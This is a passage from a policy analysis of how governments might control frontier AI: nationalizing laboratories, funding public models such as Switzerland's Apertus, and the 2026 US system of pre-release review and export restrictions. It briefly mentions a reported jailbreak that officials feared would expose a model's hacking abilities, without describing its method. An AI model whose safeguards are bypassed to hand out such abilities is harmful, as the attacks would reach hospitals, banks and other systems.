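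The law is also an unreliable basis for long-term control because Congress has to keep renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended most of it only to September 30, 2026. A House bill proposed another five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Using the law against an American AI company could make renewal harder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies". It also reports that she and a fellow Democrat warned that such use would destroy the law's bipartisan support.

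### What a purchase would cost

Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to sell shares to the public, and there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations. If each were worth a trillion dollars, buying both would cost the government $2 trillion, ten times the roughly $200 billion research and development portfolio that Congress manages. Borrowing that money at 4 percent would cost $80 billion a year in interest. The government would still not own the laboratories of Google, Meta or xAI, and Google's would be hard to separate from the rest of the company.

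A laboratory's market value includes the profits investors expect, so a government that nationalized one to slow it down would be paying for profits it did not intend to earn. Much of what it bought might not last, because models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and employees can resign. A tax paid in shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, would avoid the purchase price, but it would face the constitutional challenge its critics have already raised.

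### Taking over laboratories that fail

Buying the laboratories would cost the government much less after a market crash. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes waiting for one. They doubt that the two companies can ever make a lasting profit, because training is expensive, the leading models are much alike, and open-weight and Chinese competitors give away models only a few months behind. Even if investors gave up on them, the companies' researchers and products would still be useful to the public.

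Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centers would become regulated utilities under local or regional ownership. The new agencies would license their training data, take no advertising and aim for useful AI instead of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace people at most kinds of work. They would also save money and energy by not training several near-identical competing models.

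This plan would largely avoid the compensation problem, since a bankrupt company's shares are worth little, though its creditors would still have claims. But investors would determine when the takeover happened. Under this plan, the government could not act while the laboratories were rich, which is when they would be spending most on new models. If cheap open-weight models caused the collapse, the state would acquire the laboratories at a time when owning them mattered less. Schneier and Sanders mainly want AI that serves the public, and a late takeover could still serve that purpose.

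Others want to nationalize AI because it is dangerous. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. By that reasoning, the government can't wait for a crash to make the companies cheaper and would have to pay close to full price.

### One government project or an allied partnership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thought a startup could neither protect such a system from Chinese spies nor be trusted to command it. He expected the leading laboratories to merge their work under the government, perhaps through something like defense contracts instead of formal nationalization.

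By December 2026 the government was working much more closely with the laboratories but had not merged them. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. An executive order in June set up a voluntary way for officials to see models before release but rejected a licensing system. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but so far the government has obtained many of the benefits he expected from a merger as a customer and early tester.

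In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a partnership among the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies as an alternative to private and purely national projects. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the cost and received access according to their contribution. Belfield compares the three kinds of project on seven criteria.

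| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair and share in the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | No deployment before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk that a threatened rival turns to force | 2 | 3 | 1 |
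| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge cannot easily turn it against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgments. Lower totals are better, and the private and national projects each total 16, while the allied project totals a much better 10. But feasibility should get more than a seventh of the weight, because an allied project can provide safety and peace only if governments form it.

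Under Belfield's plan, the partners would begin by buying the next generation of chips in advance, building one large cluster in the United States and training a single frontier model on it. If that went well, they would build bigger clusters and then absorb the remaining private and national projects, partly by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership. The United States would make most of the decisions. The allies could object or leave, and their threat to leave would matter because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make much of the equipment. Their leverage would probably weaken over time, since the chips and the weights would already be in the United States under American guard.

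The plan also assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models closely, so a partnership that trained the largest model might not stay far ahead for long.

### Staff and speed

A state laboratory would probably have more trouble keeping its researchers. Belfield writes that protection against foreign intelligence services would involve cramped, windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, limits on foreign travel, and questions about employees' finances and private lives. Many government sites also exclude foreign citizens. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, and doubts that any company would adopt them unless its competitors had to as well.

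Schneier and Sanders would also put staff on civil-service pay and let anyone who disliked it leave. In their scenario, few private laboratories could afford to pay much more. But if the government took over only one or two laboratories during a boom, their researchers could join a rival. If it took over every American laboratory, they could still look for jobs abroad. People who want AI to develop more slowly may not mind a slow state laboratory, as long as its former employees do not do the same work faster elsewhere.

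Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, expects state control to reduce competition as well. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing the officials. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the agency that set airline routes and fares. Kahn found the agency so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. A government that owned AI laboratories might protect them from newcomers in the same way.

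### Power in one executive

Thierer also fears that politicians would use the laboratories for their own ends. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Like Huddleston and DeHaven, Thierer worries that similar power over an AI company would let officials shape its models' answers. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has warned conservatives about "Central Government AI", which he expects would have even more sweeping power over information and human behavior.

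The Pentagon dispute suggests that the danger extends beyond speech. Anthropic's two restrictions covered surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human direction. The company could refuse to lift them because it was independent, whereas the managers of a state laboratory would answer to the officials making the demand. Belfield ranks a national project last for resistance to misuse and cites the Manhattan Project, whose funding the government hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

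Supporters of nationalization can reply that a few executives already control the technology and voters cannot remove them. Schneier and Sanders would rely on Congress to supervise the new agencies. But private executives compete with one another and do not command an army, whereas a national project would put the strongest models under the person who controls the military and the police. Congress could give a state laboratory an independent board and require it to disclose how the government used its models. These rules would need quick enforcement. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon admitted procedural errors, yet the California court took six months to issue its final ruling, and the appeals court then upheld a parallel penalty.

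### Developers outside the government's reach

If the US government owned every American laboratory and stopped them all at their current level, Moonshot, Alibaba and other foreign developers would continue. If open-weight models remained four months behind, they would catch up in about that time. They might take longer, because some of their developers learn from the outputs of closed American models, but the government could not count on that delay.

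A takeover could also affect what China does. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. It lists a dangerous American advance among the conditions that might lead Beijing to tighten its control of its own laboratories. The two governments might then race harder, but each would be better able to keep a promise about what its laboratories would build or release. Belfield's plan ends with such agreements, with the allied partnership as the main site for monitoring and verification.

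## Building publicly funded AI models

A government can also leave the private laboratories alone and offer the public an AI model of its own. Supporters call this public AI and compare it with libraries, highways and the water supply. The government would not have to compensate shareholders, but it would have to build and maintain a model that people want to use. The public model would put pressure on private companies only if their customers could switch to it.

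### What the state has to supply

Anyone can already download the weights of many capable models for free. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives most people very little, because weights are "inert" until somebody runs them. The larger version of Switzerland's public model, Apertus, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which take up 140 gigabytes. The launch instructions in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* divide this version among four graphics processors. A school or a small clinic is unlikely to own such hardware or employ anyone who can run it.

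Ordinary free software costs almost nothing to distribute, but every answer from a large model uses processor time that someone has to pay for. A company that serves a model also learns from its users, because their questions and corrections show where the model fails and can help train the next one. When thousands of organizations each run their own copy, nobody collects this information. Tan and colleagues add that even open-source programmers subscribe to the companies' coding tools, which is much cheaper than paying for each request. This gives the companies a detailed record of how these programmers work.

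A public AI program therefore needs data, computing power for training, a team to build the model, more computing power to run it, and money to keep replacing it. Tan and colleagues propose four principles:

- **Public support:** public money pays for data, later tuning and running the model as well as the initial training.
- **Public access:** researchers, local communities and others without large resources can use and adapt competitive models.
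- **Public accountability:** governments, universities, nonprofits or other institutions that answer to the public host and maintain the models.
- **Private commitments:** companies promise openness, safety and community control, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

Public access is the hardest of these to achieve because it requires models that can compete with those of private laboratories. A state can fund and host a model that doesn't meet that standard.

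### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published the training code and the scripts for assembling the data along with the weights, so outsiders with a large enough computer could rebuild the model. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

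The team was unusually strict about data. Many websites post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated collectors should leave alone. The team followed these files as they stood in January 2025, even for pages that others had collected earlier. During training, it left some tokens out of the error calculation to keep the model from memorizing passages. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of texts that appeared 128 times in the training data.

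Training the larger version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold in the Sanders bill. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 75 times as many. The main run used about 6 million processor hours on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 processors in Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor hour, that would cost about $18 million. A small, rich country can easily afford a model of this size, but Meta's AI laboratory alone was using the equivalent of about 90 Alps supercomputers at the end of 2025.

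Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with other open models. The table gives some of their results, in percent. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, developed OLMo 2, Meta developed Llama, and Alibaba developed Qwen.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
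| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts allowed (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

The Llama and Qwen models were already nine months to a year old when Apertus came out, and the best closed models were even further ahead. OpenAI reported in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model scored 86.4 percent on MMLU. Apertus scored 69.6 percent thirty months later. Laboratories run these tests slightly differently, but not differently enough to explain such a large gap. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, said in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch, though the MMLU scores suggest a longer gap.

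More computing power would not close the whole gap. OLMo 2 has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus but scored higher on three of the five tests. The Swiss team had not yet used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which improves performance in mathematics and programming. The team's data rules also put Apertus at a disadvantage, since competitors train on material that those rules exclude.

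Apertus 1.5 followed on July 24, 2026. It can process images and audio, follows instructions better and can reason before it answers. One of the project's leaders said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its makers have also made it easier to use. CSCS runs the model for Swiss academics, and Public AI offers it to everyone through a nonprofit service that relies on donated computing power (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

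Ibrahim reports four million downloads in the first year and at least 70 known deployments. For comparison, Tan and colleagues counted about six million downloads a month for one small Llama model in January 2026, when it was 18 months old.

### Public computing in the United States and Europe

The US government has concentrated on giving researchers access to computers. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a pilot in January 2024. It served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center in San Diego. The center will run a national portal, train users and coordinate computers that mostly belong to other organizations. NSF lists more than 25 private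 partners.

NSF announced that one of those partners, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. That is about a sixth of what the main Apertus training run used, and Meta's laboratory could use it up in an hour. With computing on this scale, NAIRR can support hundreds of university projects, but it could not train a frontier model.

Its funding is also insecure. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's regular budget for 2027 to $4.0 billion, $4.8 billion less than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress may refuse, but a public model that lost its funding for two years would be obsolete by the time funding resumed.

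In California, a 2025 law on frontier AI provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. A CalMatters (2025) commentary called it a template for federal action. CalCompute is still a plan. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* sets up a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, and California Compute, a coalition of supporters, notes that the project can start only once the legislature funds it. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a $400 million computing project run by a group of universities.

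The European Union has the largest program. On July 30, 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centers for training and running models. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI centers. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), most of the public money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of being selected in early 2027. That schedule already looks tight, because in November the organizers postponed one of the two bid deadlines to February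 4, 2027, to give governments time to commit their share.

Whether the gigafactories count as public AI is debatable. Industry will lead the consortia that build and operate them, and the public will be a large customer for computing time. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thought the terms, as they stood before the call opened, resembled a subsidy for private enterprise more than a traditional public resource. Under those terms, the EU and national governments would each cover 17 percent of the investment, and the consortium would cover the rest and all the running costs. The hardware will probably be American, since the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as CDE Almería reports. The US government could therefore restrict Europe's public computing through export controls.

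### Public and private spending

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion, or $2 billion a day. The table shows how long the four companies would take, at that rate, to spend each public program's whole budget. It uses the conversion of €10 billion to $11.5 billion from eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) and NSF's figure for regional computing hubs.

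| Program | Budget | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | 25 minutes |
| NSF state and regional AI hubs | $100 million | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million | Under 5 hours |
| EU gigafactories, public share | Up to $11.5 billion over several years | Under 6 days |

Some of the companies' spending goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If only half of their spending went to AI, the times would double, and the EU's multiyear contribution would still equal less than two weeks of their AI spending.

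Europe has also spread its public computing thinly. Tan and colleagues list separate models for Swedish, Finnish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages, and concede that none of these projects had enough computing power for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million processor hours, but Tan and colleagues call its results so far unremarkable beside the leading open models. This record supports critics who expect public AI to be inefficient. In response, Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but these examples show only that public projects can succeed, not that they usually do.

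The nonprofit LAION is a more useful example. It used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that link images or sounds to text. At release, these models matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories, and one was being downloaded 14 million times a month in January 2026. Public money seems to achieve the most when it funds small, specialized models that companies have neglected or kept closed.

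### Whether a public option disciplines private companies

The usual argument for a public option is that private companies can't charge customers much more or treat them much worse if those customers can leave for an adequate public service, even one that isn't the best product. For AI, whether a public model is adequate depends on how good a model the customer needs.

The Zurich digital agency Liip (2026) tested this on a chatbot that answers questions about the city from its official website. It put the same 20 questions to Apertus 1.5 and to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and software graded the answers from 1 to 6. Luna averaged 5.15 and Apertus 4.70, and they tied on 12 questions. On 25 questions from real users, Luna averaged 5.08 and Apertus 4.92. Apertus was clearly worse at keeping to the source documents, though Liip attributes this partly to the search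 software around it. The test was small, but it suggests that a model well behind the frontier can handle much of a city's routine correspondence.

The price is a bigger problem. Apertus cost Liip about four times as much per token as Luna, so Liip gave it only half as much source material. A public model that costs more than a good commercial one does not limit what companies can charge. The state could subsidize it, but taxpayers would then pay for a weaker product.

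Apertus competes better on confidentiality. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including migration files, without sending them to a commercial provider. A news outlet in Basel runs it on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both uses require competent language skills and control over the data, but not a frontier model. A company that wants this business has to offer similar guarantees of confidentiality.

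Other work does need frontier models. Artificialy finds that Apertus still trails other open-weight models on tasks that take several independent steps, such as comparing and booking flights. An old model may also be of little help in finding security flaws when an attacker has a new one. A public model two years behind the frontier puts no pressure on companies in these markets, where they can probably charge the most.

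Cheap open-weight models from private companies already keep prices down for routine work, so Apertus adds little competition there. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop releasing weights at any time. They cite Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its coding tool and a report that Llama 4 would be the last Llama model. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, so the fear of a complete withdrawal was premature, but Meta alone decided whether to release it.

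A public model would give people an alternative if companies stopped publishing good open-weight models. While companies still publish them, a government could give people better AI for less money by hosting the best ones than by training its own. The National Deep Inference Fabric already does something similar for American researchers, who can use it to study the inner workings of models too large for their own computers. But a government that only hosted other developers' models would have no say over their training and could not replace them if the supply stopped. Keeping a smaller team to train public models would preserve the ability to replace them. It would also give regulators access to experts who don't work for the companies being regulated.

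### Open public models and diffusion

Releasing the weights of a public model gives people access by spreading the technology further. Apertus probably adds little risk, since stronger models are already available to download. Before its release, its developers checked by hand whether it would help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons and found nothing that justified a delay. A public program that reached the frontier would have a harder decision about whether to release its weights, because they might give everyone an ability that only a few closed laboratories had.

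Public ownership would not make a model easier to recall once its weights have been published. The Swiss AI Initiative responds to requests to delete personal data by adjusting its filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new version every six months but can't make them do so.

A government could instead keep the weights of its most capable models private and let the public use them through a state-run service. It could then correct or withdraw a model, and people without their own hardware would lose nothing. But Ticino could no longer run the model in-house, and outside researchers could inspect it only as far as the government allowed.

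## Government approval and restriction of new models

Between June and August 2026, the US government used an executive order, export controls and private requests to set up a system for approving new AI models before their release, without taking ownership of any laboratory. Congress passed no law authorizing the system, and the government has not published the system's rules.

### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

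In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, which could help hospitals repair their systems but also help criminals break into them. Mythos helped prompt the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a new model, but Trump dropped it in May, objecting that it would stifle innovation. The signed order allows up to 30 days, though some people in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

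Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use a classified test to measure a model's hacking abilities. If the model scores high enough, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners, which might run banks or power grids, get time to repair their systems before everyone else can use the model. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump cited only his general powers as president, not a particular statute.

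The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as the wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have a model to themselves, so the public could wait indefinitely.

On June 12, before the agencies could have set up any of this, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to direct Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues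 that officials wanted the full shutdown, since they had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They worried that a reported jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, might give anyone its hacking abilities. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The Biden administration had already planned export licensing for closed AI models, as Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* explained, but the Trump administration abandoned that plan in May 2025.

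At the government's request, rather than under a directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had first consulted two White House offices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman publicly called the restricted release "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. OpenAI had agreed to the request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models, so the government needed no legal authority and cited none.

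Officials finished the voluntary framework around August 1, the deadline in the order, and kept it secret. A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its text, the names of its participants and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government agreed in September to a narrower search but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

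The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes that list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28 are messages telling laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The messages are dated June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving customers five weeks before the framework was finished and were still doing so two months after they had cleared GPT-5.6. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal basis, but withheld that order too.

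### Why critics call it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not sell its product until the government permits it. No published rule imposes this on AI developers, but critics on the left and the right think the government has created such a system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, reaches the same conclusion.

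A developer may skip the review and release its model, but the Commerce Department can then pull the model from the market, as it did with Fable. That would hurt the developer much more than a month's delay. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't name the models or its sources, but if it is right, the interventions in June were not exceptional.

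The most basic objection is that Congress never gave the president this power. Export controls rest on a statute, but Transformer argues that the government used them for a purpose they were not designed for. Although the directive applied to foreigners, its main effect was to take a product away from Americans.

Developers also do not know what they must do to pass. The Foundation for American Innovation suspects that the administration does not know either. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to President Biden, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. If laboratories knew the standard, they could build safeguards to meet it months before release, but now they have to finish a model before they can find out whether it passes.

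A company that thinks the government is wrong has little recourse. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, exempts them from most court review and from the usual requirement for public comment. When a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there is no decision to appeal. Even if a company could sue, a case as long as Anthropic's against the Pentagon could give a rival time to release a better model before the ruling.

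Officials with this much discretion could also favor their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue could demand concessions, including changes to what the model will say. These critics don't show that any of this has happened, but the government has withheld the names of the partners it cleared, so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

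The large laboratories may not mind the system much. The order calls for the government to design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other participants. Just Security expects leading companies to use their access to officials to keep out smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture that requires no agency and hardly any rules. It notes that one law firm quickly advised companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

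Another article in Just Security makes nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the government's test is a sound basis for reviewing models but that the administration should have made the review binding. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had earlier suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". A drugmaker, however, knows what evidence the Food and Drug Administration requires, receives reasons for any refusal, and can challenge it in court.

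### The government's case

The case for the reviews is strongest in computer security. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns that the newest models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. When such a model goes on sale to the public, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Giving defenders the model a few weeks early could prevent a great deal of harm. During the Fable restriction, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

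Both restrictions were short. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Officials also have a reason to keep their tests secret, because publishing a test would show attackers which abilities officials worry about and which ones they can detect.

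These arguments justify a short delay and a classified test, but they do not require the government to hide who decides, how long the decision may take or how a company can contest it. It is also unclear whether the government can run the tests. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the process. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and the staff to test the top models. The NSA, an intelligence agency with its own uses for hacking tools, may therefore decide in practice which models the public can have.

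### Other rules for frontier models

On September 29, 2026, the administration also signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Unlike the secret framework, which concerns whether a particular model may go on sale, the Accord concerns how a company manages risk in general. An auditor may find a problem that officials would miss, but the public commitments do not give auditors the power to stop a release.

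The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The president would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Such a law would resolve the main legal objections to the present system and bind future presidents.

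European and Californian law mostly regulate frontier models by imposing duties on their developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can later demand that they restrict or withdraw it and can fine them if they refuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. The state can fine companies that break these rules but cannot block a model's release. California's rules may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

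### Legal limits on approval

Any approval law Congress wrote would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who support restrictions on dangerous models, examine how courts might apply it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In a 1990s case about encryption, a federal appeals court protected source code, which programmers read and discuss, but not the machine-readable version of a program. Mark and Scher think a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, resemble the machine-readable version because people don't communicate ideas by reading them. They expect courts to protect training algorithms and the text people produce with a model.

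A law that requires permission before someone may speak is a prior restraint. Courts accept some such licensing systems, such as parade permits, if the law includes four safeguards. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The 2026 system would do badly on the four safeguards.

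| Safeguard | What the 2026 system provides |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval or refusal | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| A prompt decision | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access; no stated limit before public release |
| Review by a court | No right under the order that a company can enforce |
| The government must justify a refusal | No such duty in the order |

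The government can reply that a voluntary review is not a license and needs no safeguards. That argument might not protect officials who used the review to change what a model says about politics, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. The ruling helps a company less if its model has failed a hacking test.

Courts would also look at what the tests measure. If officials check whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, they are judging the content of its answers. A rule based on the content of speech must serve a compelling public interest and restrict little more speech than necessary, a standard few laws meet. Mark and Scher believe an approval law could meet it, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring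 proof of a planned attack. They expect judges to find AI-assisted weapons a more convincing danger than a loss of human control over AI, which some courts may consider too speculative.

Administrative law is probably the greater obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The release of frontier models is surely such a question. Mark and Scher find no agency with that permission. They doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market.

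Even an agency with clear authority would be slow to issue a rule. It would normally have to send a proposed rule to the White House for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, respond to them, and send the final rule back for up to another 90 days. These steps add up to seven to eight months, not counting drafting, and a complicated rule with a 180-day comment period would take about a year. By then, free models might already have the abilities the rule describes. An agency can skip some of these steps for military matters or emergencies, and Congress could exempt it from others. A law could, for example, require a decision within 30 days and a published reason for every refusal. The administration acted quickly by skipping procedural steps and also giving no reasons.

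### Restricting research

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous capability earlier could classify the research behind it, following the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret from the moment someone produces it. Mark and Scher think courts would treat such a rule for AI much more harshly than a licensing system, because it would forbid publication outright. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the 1971 case in which it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a court to block a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

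In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement on December 5, the two laboratories confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. That week, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

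### Models the government cannot hold back

The government could withdraw Fable, but no approval rule can recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if the government applies them at the right points. One such point is when an American company plans to publish a model's weights, because the company holds the only authorized copies until it publishes them.

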